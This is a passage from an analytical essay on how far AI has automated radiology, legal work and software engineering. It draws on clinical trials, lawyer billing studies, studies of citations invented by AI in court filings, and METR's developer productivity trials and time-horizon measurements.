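log odds of disease = *b* × evidence from the AI + *d* × the radiologist's own assessment

If a radiologist combined the evidence perfectly, *b* and *d* would both equal 1, and the first term would count only what the AI added to the radiologist's own information. Radiologists instead gave the AI's prediction too little weight (*b* was smaller than *d*) and treated it as independent of their own, even though both came from the same X-ray. Suppose a shadow leads a radiologist to put the odds of disease at 3 to 1, and the AI's prediction, based on the same shadow, would triple the odds if it were independent evidence. Combining them as independent evidence gives 9 to 1, even though the AI has added nothing new. In practice, confident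 AI predictions improved radiologists' accuracy and uncertain ones reduced it.

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless training can correct these mistakes, hospitals should give most cases to either a radiologist or AI alone, and few to a radiologist assisted by AI. This challenges the popular view that a person and a machine together are always better than either alone.

The experiment is the best evidence here that an unlisted step matters, but it may overstate the value of the clinical history. Accuracy meant agreement with a panel of five specialists who had seen the history, so if the history sometimes misled everyone in the same direction, it would appear more useful than it was. The history was also already in the hospital's records. Developers had left it out because privacy rules make it hard to collect for training, and a model that accepts text as well as images could use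 it. The experiment therefore explains why an image-only system stalls, but it doesn't show that a radiologist will always be needed to read the history. It also could not test the value of comparing images, because the patients had no earlier X-rays.

### Breast screening in Sweden

The strongest evidence that AI can reduce reading time in practice comes from a Swedish trial of breast screening. Kristina Lång of Lund University and colleagues randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or to AI-supported screening. In the AI group, software rated each mammogram for risk and marked suspicious areas. Two radiologists read the mammograms with the highest ratings, and one read the rest.

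This reduced the number of readings by 44%. Radiologists in the AI group also found more cancers, 338 compared with 262, with nearly the same rate of false alarms. Some of the extra cancers might never have caused harm, so the researchers waited to see how many women developed cancer between screening rounds. They reported in the Lancet in January 2026 that there were 1.55 such cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other. The difference could be due to chance, but the trial showed that screening with AI was no worse by the standard set in advance.

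Reading a mammogram takes a lot of judgment, yet AI took over a large part of the work. Screening may suit AI unusually well because the images are standardised and most of the women screened are healthy. The time saving also came from removing the second reader. In the US, one radiologist normally reads each screening mammogram, so a hospital could not save time in the same way without letting AI read some mammograms alone.

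### Why demand for radiologists continued

Growing scan volumes can explain why hospitals want more radiologists, but not why a radiologist still reads almost every scan. If AI could read all the extra scans alone, hospitals would not need more people to read them. The growth began long before AI was common. *Workload for radiologists during on-call hours* (Bruls and Kwee, 2020) found that the on-call workload at one Dutch hospital quadrupled between 2006 and 2020. Radiologists became much faster when hospitals replaced film with digital images in the early 2000s. Works in Progress reports that productivity for CT scans at one Vancouver hospital rose by 98% within a year, with no layoffs. Quicker results encouraged doctors to order more scans, and US imaging per insured patient rose by 60% from 2000 to 2008.

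Law and payment rules explain much of why a person still makes the final reading. Medicare and Medicaid, the main US public health insurance programmes, pay for a scan only if a licensed doctor makes that reading, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. Malpractice insurers often refuse to cover a diagnosis that software makes alone. Payment rules can probably hold back software that works well, since they have spread software that didn't. In 2001 Medicare began paying radiologists extra for using software that marked suspicious areas on mammograms. By 2010 they used it for about 74% of mammograms, even though a study of 430,000 mammograms had found that clinics with the software did 20% more biopsies without detecting more cancer.

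Weak performance outside test settings also held back AI tools, at least earlier ones. Works in Progress reports that accuracy can fall by as much as 20 percentage points on images from another hospital. Developers often leave blurred or ambiguous images out of the training data. One radiologist described a tool that mistook surgical staples for bleeding. The hospital Lebovitz and colleagues studied helps separate this explanation from the legal one. Its radiologists meant to keep the final decision themselves, so the law was not an obstacle, but the tools still disappointed them.

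In the Swedish trial, by contrast, the AI performed well, one radiologist remained responsible for each mammogram, and reading work fell by almost half. For screening, the need for a responsible person now looks like a bigger barrier than accuracy. Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, goes further, saying, "We could replace a great deal of radiologists with AI at this moment." Seth quotes him in a reply, *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk*, and argues that AI doesn't yet reproduce radiologists' judgment. Neither is neutral, since Katz would save on salaries and Seth works for a company that sells AI tools to radiologists.

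AI can also create work. *Workload of diagnostic radiologists in the foreseeable future* (2021) reviewed recent research and concluded that more than 86% of the AI applications studied would add to radiologists' workload, mostly because of extra processing and interpretation. Radiologists also have to catch the errors of a system that is usually right, which Knowable Magazine describes as a difficult skill that many doctors haven't been trained in. In Issue Number One's *AI promised productivity gains for radiologists. Reality is far more complicated* (2026), the radiologist Andrew Moriarity compares this period to the early days of self-driving cars, when a car needed more people than usual to operate it.

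Hidden subtasks therefore explain part of the stall. Radiologists interpret an image using the patient's history and earlier scans, and several AI systems did worse without that information. A cognitive task analysis before 2016 would probably have found both steps, which would have given a forecaster good reason to doubt that an image-only system could replace radiologists in five years. But it would have revealed little about insurance or Medicare, and both steps use information that hospitals already store. The hidden steps explain the disappointing tools of 2019 better than they explain radiologists' continued role in 2026.

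### Where AI reads without a radiologist

The best way to separate the legal barriers from the others is to look at cases where regulators let AI read images alone. For the US Food and Drug Administration to allow this, the developer must show that the software will reject images it can't handle. IDx-DR, which checks photographs of the eye for damage caused by diabetes, met this standard. It works only for adults who haven't already been diagnosed with this damage, and it must refer the patient to a specialist if the photographs are poor. The manufacturer agrees to cover losses from the software's mistakes if the clinic follows the rules. IDx-DR does work that an eye specialist, not a radiologist, would otherwise do, so it is only a precedent for radiology.

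The Lithuanian company Oxipit received European certification in 2022 for software that reports on chest X-rays without a radiologist when it finds nothing abnormal. Pranav Rajpurkar, who worked on the experiment with 227 radiologists, and the cardiologist Eric Topol have proposed a similar arrangement. In the version described in a press release from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), AI clears normal scans and passes abnormal ones to a radiologist. Langlotz cites research suggesting that AI could clear up to half of screening mammograms and up to 40% of outpatient X-rays.

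These systems leave the hardest judgments to people. Radiologists would then see a higher proportion of difficult cases, and trainees would see fewer routine ones. Aristidou points out that routine work teaches trainees the judgment they later need to supervise AI, so hospitals might keep some of it for them even when software could do it.

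## Law: research, drafting and judgment about the client

Lawyers spend most of their time reading, writing and talking, and much of what they read is already digital. In 2023 forecasters ranked law among the fields most exposed to language models. A 2017 study of lawyers' bills had forecast much smaller savings.

### The 2023 forecasts

In *The Potentially Large Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Economic Growth* (2023), Hatzius, Briggs and colleagues at Goldman Sachs estimated that AI could automate 44% of legal work in the US, compared with about 25% of work overall. Only office and administrative support scored higher, at 46%. The economists took 39 general work activities from O\*NET, classified 13 of them as open to automation, and assumed that AI could handle tasks up to level 4 on O\*NET's seven-point scale of difficulty. The result depends on that cut-off, which they chose themselves.

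Readers soon disagreed about what the 44% measured. The legal blog 3 Geeks, in *44% of Investment Bankers Think They Can Make Lots of Money* (2023), found the press coverage confusing. Goldman Sachs's own report is inconsistent, describing the figure as a share of tasks in the text and as a share of employment in the chart. The report also assumes, for illustration, that AI is likely to replace jobs with at least half of their work exposed. The legal average is just below that threshold, but the report still names legal and administrative work as the fields where it expects replacement, presumably because some jobs in them exceed it.

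Felten, Raj and Seamans (2023), in *How will Language Modelers like ChatGPT Affect Occupations and Industries?*, rated human abilities instead of tasks. They combined O\*NET's data on 52 abilities, such as oral comprehension and inductive reasoning, with crowdsourced ratings of how closely each ability relates to language modelling. On the resulting measure, legal services ranked first among industries. Judges ranked 17th among occupations, and lawyers were not in the top 20. Felten and colleagues took no position on whether AI would replace these workers or help them.

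A score based on abilities doesn't use a list of tasks, so it can't leave one out. But it doesn't account for whether AI would receive the information a task requires. Interviewing a nervous client requires good oral comprehension, so this task raises the exposure score of legal work even if no AI system is present at the interview.

### A forecast from lawyers' bills

In *Can Robots Be Lawyers?* (2017), Remus and Levy started from invoices that law firms sent to corporate clients between 2012 and early 2015. Lawyers label their billed time using 114 standard task codes, which Remus and Levy grouped into 13 categories. Over 18 months they also interviewed computer scientists, developers of legal software and practising lawyers to find out which parts of each task a computer could do.

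Unlike a task list, the invoices show how much time each task takes. *How much of what lawyers do can be automated?* contrasts this study with one by the consultancy McKinsey, which took its tasks from O\*NET. McKinsey's list includes arbitrating disputes and drafting legislation, which most lawyers seldom do.

Remus and Levy sorted the categories by how much they expected software to reduce lawyers' hours. The table applies their estimates to firms with more than 1,000 lawyers.

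| Expected effect | Main tasks | Share of hours | Reduction in those hours | Reduction in all hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Reviewing documents for litigation | 4.1% | 85% | 3.5 points |
| Moderate | Legal analysis and strategy, drafting standard documents, due diligence, research | 39.7% | 19% | 7.5 points |
| Light | Court appearances, legal writing, advising clients, investigating facts, negotiating | 56.0% | 5% | 2.8 points |
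| Total | | 99.8% | | 13.8 points |

They gave the total as 13%, or about 2.5% a year over five years, assuming that the amount of legal work stayed the same.

The calculation is easy to follow, but some of its inputs are weak. The 19% comes from a case study of a bank and the 5% from research on electronic medical records. The invoices leave out solo practitioners, who made up about 40% of US lawyers, and the contract lawyers to whom firms had already outsourced much of their document review. Legal research accounts for only 0.5% of hours, perhaps because clients dislike paying for it and lawyers record it under other codes.

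The forecast covered roughly the following decade, which is almost over. Its estimate for legal writing looks much too low. Remus and Levy expected software to save 5% of that time, but in a trial described below, AI reduced the time law students needed for most assignments by 12% to 37%. If AI now saves a quarter of the time lawyers spend on writing, drafting, research and analysis, and the other estimates stay the same, the total reduction would be about 18%. At 37%, the top of the trial's range, it would be about 24%.

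Both figures are well below 44%, mainly because lawyers spend so much time on other things. They are only estimates of what AI could save. Researchers could find out whether hours have fallen by repeating the study with recent invoices and the same task codes.

### What makes a lawyer effective

According to Pitt Law's *Effective Lawyering Skills*, Marjorie Shultz and Sheldon Zedeck held interviews and focus groups with lawyers, judges, law students, professors and some clients to find out what makes a lawyer effective, and identified 26 factors. The list in The Bar Examiner's *Empirical Research on the Core Competencies Needed to Practice Law* includes researching the law and writing, but also listening, practical judgment and seeing the world through other people's eyes.

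Shultz and Zedeck then tested whether they could predict these qualities. According to a summary from LETR, a review of legal education in England and Wales, 1,100 law school alumni took part and researchers collected more than 4,000 appraisals of their work. Scores on the US law school admission test predicted only the few factors closest to academic reasoning, which is a reason to be cautious about using an AI's exam results to forecast its performance as a lawyer. But the alumni came mostly from one selective law school, so their scores probably varied little, and that alone would make the test look less predictive.

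*26 Lawyering Effectiveness Factors* (Shultz and Zedeck, 2018) shows that legal work involves more than research and drafting. It includes practical judgment, defined as determining "effective and realistic approaches to problems". The factors do not show what any particular judgment depends on, so a forecaster would also need to know what a lawyer notices when an approach is unrealistic and whether that information is recorded in the case file.

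Drawing on interviews, Remus and Levy argued that lawyers must often predict things other than court decisions, such as how an opponent will react to a settlement offer. Clients also want a lawyer's own judgment and reassurance, and sometimes need a lawyer to talk them out of a plan. Junior lawyers do this kind of work too. Associates in their first two years spent 14% of their billed time investigating facts, compared with 7% for partners.

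Neither study was a cognitive task analysis, so the evidence for hidden subtasks in law is less detailed than the evidence from nurses and surgeons.

### One memo, step by step

An invented example shows where such steps might occur. A customer of a small software company is 60 days late with a payment, and the company's manager emails its lawyer to ask, "Can we terminate the contract?" The listed task is to research the question and write a memo. The AI system considered in the table has access to the contract, the company's emails and legal databases.

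| Step | Where the information is | Would the AI system have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Find out whether the manager wants to end the contract or just get paid | The manager's answer to a question | No, unless it asks |
| Read the termination clause | The contract | Yes |
| Find cases on whether late payment justifies termination | Legal databases | Yes |
| Check that each case is still good law and applies in this state | Legal databases | Yes, if it has the right subscriptions |
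| Predict how the customer will react | Past dealings, and perhaps rumours about its finances | Partly |
| Predict how the local judge would see the dispute | Past rulings and other lawyers' experience | Partly |
| Recommend what to do | How much risk and expense the company will accept | No, unless it asks |

A memo that answers only the question in the email could be legally correct and still lead the company to terminate the contract and lose a customer who would have paid after a phone call.

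The first and last steps are hidden but not necessarily tacit, since the manager could probably answer both questions in a few minutes. An AI system could ask them too, so it lacks these inputs only if it doesn't ask. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) warns that models may build an answer on a user's mistaken legal premise. A good lawyer would question the premise first.

Some other steps that seem to require experience have turned out to be open to automation. Lawyers value knowing how a particular judge thinks, but Remus and Levy reported that statistical models of judges' past decisions were often more accurate than people's predictions. Juries were much harder to predict. Remus and Levy also expected lawyers to keep setting the terms of each legal search, because a client's facts rarely match the leading cases closely. But AI agents now choose many of their own searches.

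### Trials with law students

*Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024) reports the first randomised trial of AI assistance with legal analysis. In the trial, GPT-4 made law students much faster but improved the quality of their work only slightly and inconsistently.

Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Powered Lawyering*, then tested two newer tools: o1-preview, an early OpenAI model that reasons at length before answering, and Vincent AI, a legal research tool that retrieves sources and bases its answers on them. LawNext's *Another New Study of Legal AI* (2025) reports that 127 students at two US law schools took part. Each student completed two assignments without AI, two with o1-preview and two with Vincent AI. Two law firms helped fund the trial, and the makers of both tools provided free access.

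Both tools improved work quality on four of the six assignments. They saved time on five, with reductions of 14% to 37% for Vincent AI and 12% to 28% for o1-preview. The published paper reports productivity gains of 50% to 130%. A 37% time saving alone would raise output per hour by 59%, so the larger gains presumably also reflect better quality.

Accuracy improved less than clarity and organisation. According to LawNext, the clearest gain in accuracy came when students used o1-preview to analyse a complaint (the document that opens a lawsuit) that the researchers had given them. That fits the idea that AI does best when everything it needs is in the file. Neither tool improved the quality of a non-disclosure agreement, the only contract in the trial. This may be because a good agreement depends on what the client will concede, or because such agreements are fairly standard and left little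 to improve.

Schwarcz and colleagues have since run a trial with about 100 students. Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning* reports that recent AI tools improved overall performance by nearly 60%, and that using AI early on did not reduce students' later understanding of the legal principles. Minnesota Law Magazine's *Research Insights* (2026) cautions that the trial's assignments were more structured than many assignments in legal practice.

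AI also does well against practising lawyers when somebody else has written the question. Vals AI's *VLAIR* compared four AI products, including ChatGPT, with a group of lawyers on 200 questions about US law. All four beat the lawyers overall, and LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) reports that their scores were within four points of one another. One product, Alexi, was 80% accurate, compared with 71% for the lawyers, according to a press release on Business Wire. Scott's *AI beats lawyers at legal research, study finds* reports that lawyers still did better on questions that needed a more nuanced answer.

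These tests are strong evidence that AI can do much of the listed research and drafting work. But we can learn little from them about hidden subtasks, because the researchers had already set the question and nobody had to find out what a client really wanted or would accept.

Accounts from law firms tend to describe adoption instead of results, so they do little to fill that gap. Stanford Law School's *Law, Disrupted* reports that AI is already part of lawyers' everyday software, that firms are adopting it at different speeds, and that tools for building AI agents have sped up the change since 2025. It includes the hopeful view that AI will help junior associates learn faster. None of this shows how many hours firms have saved or whether they now hire fewer junior lawyers.

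### Invented citations and the cost of checking

Lawyers support their arguments by citing earlier court decisions, and language models sometimes invent them. Mata v. Avianca made the problem famous in 2023, when lawyers filed fictional decisions that ChatGPT had written.

Legal publishers offered retrieval-augmented generation as a remedy. The system searches a legal database, then gives the documents it finds to a language model, which writes an answer from them. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested the claims of LexisNexis and its competitor Thomson Reuters with more than 200 legal questions. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained false information or wrongly claimed that a source supported it. By this definition, the publishers' tools hallucinated on 17% to 33%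 of questions. The best of them, Lexis+ AI, answered 65% of questions accurately.

Retrieval is particularly hard in law because a document can match the words of a question and still be the wrong authority. A case may come from another state, or a later court may have overruled it. Lexis+ AI once applied an abortion-law standard that the US Supreme Court had abandoned. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) therefore argues that tests should check whether an authority supports the specific claim in the relevant court and date, not just whether it exists.

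Newer models don't always invent fewer citations. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) gave 92 drafting requests to eight generations of ChatGPT models and checked more than 8,000 citations. The share of invented citations fell from around 25% with GPT-3.5 to 1.23% with the best version of GPT-4o, then rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1 in late 2025.

In *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026), language models had to choose which of several statements described what a court had decided in a cited case. Demir removed the correct statement from 1,670 of the questions and added the option "none of these". Six models still chose a wrong statement in 38% to 86% of those questions. The models were mostly small, cheap ones on low reasoning settings, so the strongest models may do better.

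The three studies measure different things, so their error rates are not directly comparable.

| Study | What counted as an error | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Magesh and colleagues | False information, or a source that did not support the claim | 17% to 33% of answers |
| Liu and colleagues, best GPT-4o | A case that did not exist or had the wrong name | 1.23% of citations |
| Liu and colleagues, GPT-5.1 | The same | 6.57% of citations |
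| Demir | Choosing a statement when none was correct | 38% to 86% of such questions |

Even a low error rate can mean a lot of checking. Suppose a brief has 20 citations and errors occur independently. If 1.23% of citations are invented, about 22% of briefs would contain at least one, and at 6.57% about 74% would. A lawyer who can't tell in advance which citations are wrong has to look up all of them. Liu and colleagues also found that newer models cite more cases per document and that those cases are less famous, so they take longer to check.

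AI can do some of this checking. Liu and colleagues gave GPT-5 search tools and asked it to find errors they had planted in real briefs, along with false case summaries that models had written. It found 84% of them, but its combined score for finding errors and avoiding false alarms implies that only about two in five of its warnings were correct. It also took an average of 15 steps for each short excerpt and found only 53% of the wrong page references. One reason for its mistakes was limited access to commercial databases and page numbers, which somebody could fix by paying for a subscription or publishing the data.

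A real case that does not support the argument is harder to catch than an invented one, because the checker has to read and understand the decision. This part of checking depends most on legal judgment. Combining different models may reduce the work. When Demir accepted a language model's answer only if a second, cheaper model agreed, the number of wrong citations fell by half.

Courts now deal with these errors every week. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* is a public database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. Demir reports that one public tracker listed 2,203 matters by October 2026, 1,264 of them from that year. In 933 matters, someone had cited a real authority for something it did not support. *76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations* (Lee, 2026) includes both confirmed and suspected cases. The errors extend beyond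 citations. The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal* describes a filing with police testimony that ChatGPT had made up.

We can't tell from these totals how often AI-assisted filings contain errors, because nobody knows how many such filings there are. The number of cases could rise because more people use AI or because judges look harder for mistakes. But the cases do show that when a lawyer saves time by not checking a brief, the other side's lawyers, the court's clerks or the judge must check it instead. Liu and colleagues expect cheaper drafting to increase the number of filings. That would give everyone more to check, and it would undermine Remus and Levy's assumption that the amount of legal work stays constant.

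Most of this trouble only partly supports the claim about hidden subtasks, because looking up a citation is routine and any lawyer would mention it if asked. The models make errors because they lack ability, and the work of finding those errors stalls automation.

### Who answers for the work

A US lawyer who signs a federal court filing is responsible for it, whatever tool produced the draft. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that a judge in a Delaware case found that three lawyers had broken the rules of professional conduct by filing a brief with citations that AI had invented. One of them had received the brief at the last minute but took responsibility for its errors. The judge fined the other two $3,000.

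Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, analysed the US cases in Charlotin's database. In cases involving a lawyer and a payment, the median payment was $3,000 and the largest was about $110,000. Some penalties are more serious than a fine. In June 2026, a federal appeals court suspended two lawyers from practising before it for six months.

This responsibility is a legal barrier, not evidence of hidden judgment, and it doesn't determine how many hours a lawyer must work. Partners already sign documents that associates have written. With a reliable enough AI system, one lawyer could sign for far more work, so fewer lawyers than today could meet the legal requirement to have a lawyer for each filing.

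New rules could make checking compulsory however good AI becomes. Demir reports that the State Bar of California has proposed requiring lawyers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and are accurate. Under a proposal in Texas, anyone who signs a filing would vouch that its citations and quotations are not fabricated.

Remus and Levy also note that some companies seek a lawyer's advice so that they can later defend themselves by showing that they followed it. The same advice from an AI system might not give them the same protection, so these companies could keep using lawyers even after AI had learned to do the work.

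Looking at people who represent themselves in court can separate professional responsibility from the other barriers, because no lawyer has to sign for them. Vaquill counted 885 US cases in Charlotin's database that involved such people, compared with 587 that involved lawyers. People acting alone know their own goals and how much risk they will accept, and can tell the AI system both. But they usually lack the training and database subscriptions to check its answers, which suggests that checking is a serious barrier even when the client's wishes are known. Charlotin's database records invented material, not bad advice, so it would not include a case in which AI gave someone a well-cited answer to the wrong question.

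## Software engineering: knowing an established codebase

Professional programmers seldom start from scratch and spend much of their time changing large programs that other people have written over many years. Apart from that, programming looks even easier to automate than legal research, because the work consists of text, developers usually keep all of it in one place, and an AI system can run a program to see whether it works.

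A program's source code is its codebase. Developers keep it in a repository, along with a record of every past change. To fix a bug or add a feature, a developer submits new code as a pull request, and the project's maintainers decide whether to merge it. A task list might describe this work as correcting errors in existing software, which leaves out what the developer must first know about the program.

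### What the code does not explain

Researchers had documented some of this knowledge long before AI agents arrived. For *Information Needs in Collocated Software Development Teams* (2007), Ko, DeLine and Venolia watched 17 developers at a large software company for 90 minutes each and noted what information they looked for. The questions developers most often had to put off included why someone had written code a particular way and what a program was supposed to do. Often the only person who knew the answer was an unavailable coworker.

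Suppose a program contains a line that converts dates to an outdated format. A newcomer might delete it as clutter, but the developer who wrote it knows that one customer's old software still needs that format. An AI agent with access to the repository could find this reason if the developer explained it in a comment or an old discussion; otherwise, the reason is a missing input for the agent.

A forecaster who knew about the 2007 study could reasonably have predicted that AI would help less in old codebases than in new ones, especially where nobody had recorded the reasons for past decisions.

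### A trial on developers' own projects

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, ran a randomised trial in this setting. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports that 16 developers completed 246 tasks between February and June 2025. They worked on open-source projects they had contributed to for five years on average. The codebases averaged 1.1 million lines.

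Each developer listed real bugs and features to work on, splitting up anything that would take more than about two hours. They predicted how long each task would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

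Choosing the tasks before the coin toss avoided a problem with earlier studies, which counted lines of code or pull requests. AI can increase both without getting more done, for example by writing longer code. Becker and colleagues measured the time developers reported spending on each task, including changes they made after a colleague reviewed the code:

change in time = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time with AI forbidden) − 1

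After adjustment for task difficulty, the trial's estimate was that tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a 95% confidence interval of 2% to 39%. The evidence that AI slowed these developers down is therefore stronger than the evidence for how much. The unadjusted difference was 34%, but the tasks assigned to AI happened to be slightly harder, judging by the developers' own predictions.

| Who estimated the effect | Change in time with AI |
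|---|---|
| 34 economics experts, in advance | −39% |
| 54 machine-learning experts, in advance | −38% |
| The developers, in advance | −24% |
| The developers, after finishing | −20% |
| Measured result | +19% |

### Why experience did not correct the forecast

The developers were reasonably good at predicting how long a task would take. Their predictions had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, both with and without AI. But they misjudged the difference AI made, even after weeks of using the tools.

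This difference is hard to learn from experience because a developer does each task only once and never finds out how long it would have taken the other way. Code that appears within seconds may also make a stronger impression than the minutes spent correcting it.

The mistake may have contributed to the slowdown. Developers could ignore AI whenever it didn't help, so access to it shouldn't have made them slower, but they kept using it because they thought it was saving them time. Some also found that working with AI took less effort, so they may have accepted a slower pace.

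Forecasters need to be careful about what they ask practitioners. The developers who wrongly believed that AI had saved them time also described specific failures, such as edits in the wrong part of the code. An interview can collect those details even if the practitioner misjudges the overall effect. The outside experts, who were economists and machine-learning researchers, gave even less accurate estimates of that effect than the developers, although these experts had a detailed description of the trial and most stood to earn up to $50 for an accurate answer.

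### Four explanations for the slowdown

Becker and colleagues used interviews, surveys and screen recordings to examine 21 possible causes. They found evidence for five. One is the developers' over-optimism, and the other four concern the work itself.

| Possible cause | Main evidence | What kind of obstacle it is |
|---|---|---|
| Developers already knew the code well | AI slowed them down more on familiar tasks | AI has less to add |
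| The codebases were large and complex | Developers described stray edits and new errors | Lack of ability |
| AI's output was unreliable | Developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions | Lack of ability, and checking cost |
| Developers relied on unwritten knowledge | Developers' comments | Missing input |

Unwritten knowledge is the cause most relevant to the claim about hidden subtasks, but it has the weakest evidence. One developer compared AI to a new contributor on the project. Another explained that the model had no information about what data the program would receive, and so had no basis for keeping a particular line for compatibility with older versions. These comments fit the 2007 study well. However, the researchers sometimes asked developers about specific hypotheses, which could have influenced the answers, and they did not measure how much time developers lost because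 of the missing knowledge.

A simple explanation for the greater slowdown on familiar tasks is that someone who already knows exactly what to change can make the change quickly, so even a perfect assistant would save little time. The slowdown could also point to unwritten knowledge, but that explanation is less simple.

The evidence for checking is better because the researchers could see it on the recordings. Three-quarters of the developers said they read every line that AI wrote, and more than half often had to make major changes. The projects had high standards, so developers couldn't accept code that merely worked. On the recorded tasks, developers spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI's output when they could use AI. For a task that took 119 minutes, that would be about 11 minutes, more than half of the extra 19. This estimate is rough, because developers also spent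 time writing prompts and waiting, and saved some time on coding and searching.

The 44% of developers who had used Cursor before the trial slowed down by a similar amount to the rest, and there was no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of use. This weakens the objection that the developers needed more practice with the tool. A more serious limitation is that 16 experts on mature projects are not typical of programmers. In an earlier experiment that Becker and colleagues cite, developers who wrote a simple web server from scratch were 56% faster with AI. They had no old code to understand, and they could tell from automatic tests when they had finished.

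### Code that passes the tests but not the review

SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real bug fixes from twelve popular repositories, also uses automatic tests to grade models. Epoch AI notes that most of the bugs are simple. Code that passes the project's tests may still not meet a maintainer's other requirements.

METR (2026) measured the difference by asking four maintainers from three of these projects to review 296 pull requests written by AI models from mid-2024 to late 2025. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human fixes that the projects had merged years before, and METR did not tell them which code came from AI. They accepted only 68% of the human fixes, so METR scored each model relative to that figure. A model with a 34% acceptance rate would score 50%.

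On average, the models scored 24 percentage points lower when maintainers judged their code than when automatic tests did. Even after adjustment, maintainers would not have merged about half of the AI code that passed the tests.

The table combines the maintainers' reasons with an earlier finding from Becker and colleagues that agents based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet often got the main part of a task right but left out other things the project required. The last column is a rough assessment, since neither study tested where an agent could have found each requirement.

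| Requirement | What AI did wrong | Could an agent learn it from the repository? |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the project's style | Wrote wordy code or ignored its conventions | Usually, from written rules or similar code |
| Document the change | Left out important documentation | Usually, from earlier changes |
| Add tests for the new code | Left out important tests | Usually, from earlier changes |
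| Keep the rest of the program working | Fixed one thing and broke another | Often, by tracing what depends on the code |
| Solve the whole problem | Passed the tests without fully fixing the bug | Partly, if the bug report is complete |

Most of these requirements are hidden subtasks, but few are tacit. A maintainer could easily tell a newcomer to add tests, and many projects include this in their written guidelines. Some judgments are harder to specify. The maintainers rejected about a third of the human fixes, even though the same projects had once accepted them, which suggests that reviewers' preferences vary or that standards change.

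The comparison was also harder on AI than ordinary work would be, because the models had only one attempt, while human developers usually revise their code after a review. METR therefore doesn't treat the gap as a fixed limit on what the models could do, and expects better instructions to remove many of the problems. Newer models were already writing better code, which was the main improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the next model in the comparison.

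### Developers who would not work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported the results the following February.

| Group | Change in time with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, 10 of the original developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

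Both estimates from the second trial show a speedup, but both intervals include zero. The results probably understate the benefit of AI, because developers avoided the trial when they expected AI to help most. Some refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. One said they avoided any task that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 hours by hand. Another completed none of the tasks for which AI was forbidden.

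Lower pay probably made this worse. METR had cut the rate from $150 an hour to $50, so developers gave up less money by turning down the trial. Timing the work had also become difficult, because a developer might start an agent on one task and do something else while it ran.

A reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, starts from an overall speedup of about 6% and estimates how much larger it could be if the missing tasks and developers were the ones that benefited most. Under assumptions that deliberately favoured a large effect, the answer was about 20%. The estimate helps show how much selection might matter, but it can't replace data on work developers never submitted.

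METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that newer models speed developers up, but that this type of trial can no longer measure by how much. The direction seems right, because the ten developers who took part in both trials went from a measured slowdown to a measured speedup. Developers' refusal to work without AI is weaker evidence, since those in the first trial also wanted to use tools that were slowing them down.

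Company data since then suggest that some of the work has moved from writing code to checking it. According to the technology publisher O'Reilly, Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers in late 2025, and they reported a 50% gain in productivity. The first METR trial is a good reason to distrust such estimates. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI programming, cites records of 22,000 developers from the company Faros AI. Individual developers still produced more in May 2026, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request had all grown several times faster than output.

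These records show why a trial that times only the person writing the code could miss extra work for others on the team. If a developer saves an hour and a reviewer spends another 40 minutes, the team saves only 20 minutes. The records don't establish whether AI caused the increases or whether the extra code was worth the extra bugs.

### From one-hour tasks to 27-hour tasks

METR's best-known measure of progress is the time horizon. To calculate it, researchers estimate how long each task in a large set takes a skilled person, then find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon is expected to complete about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours, though it may need only minutes for each.

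The best models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025, when the first developer trial was under way. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues) reported horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate a horizon grows tenfold in a year, compared with about threefold at the seven-month doubling time that METR (2026) had originally found for 2019 to 2025.

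The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. In January 2026, METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the rest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons too high or too low by a factor of 2.3.

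Forecasters who followed this measure did better than those who predicted the result of the developer trial. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes a January forecast that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks, a new model had an estimated horizon of 12 hours, and Cotra decided the forecast was much too low. November's figure of 27 hours is close to the original forecast, although METR was using different tasks by then.

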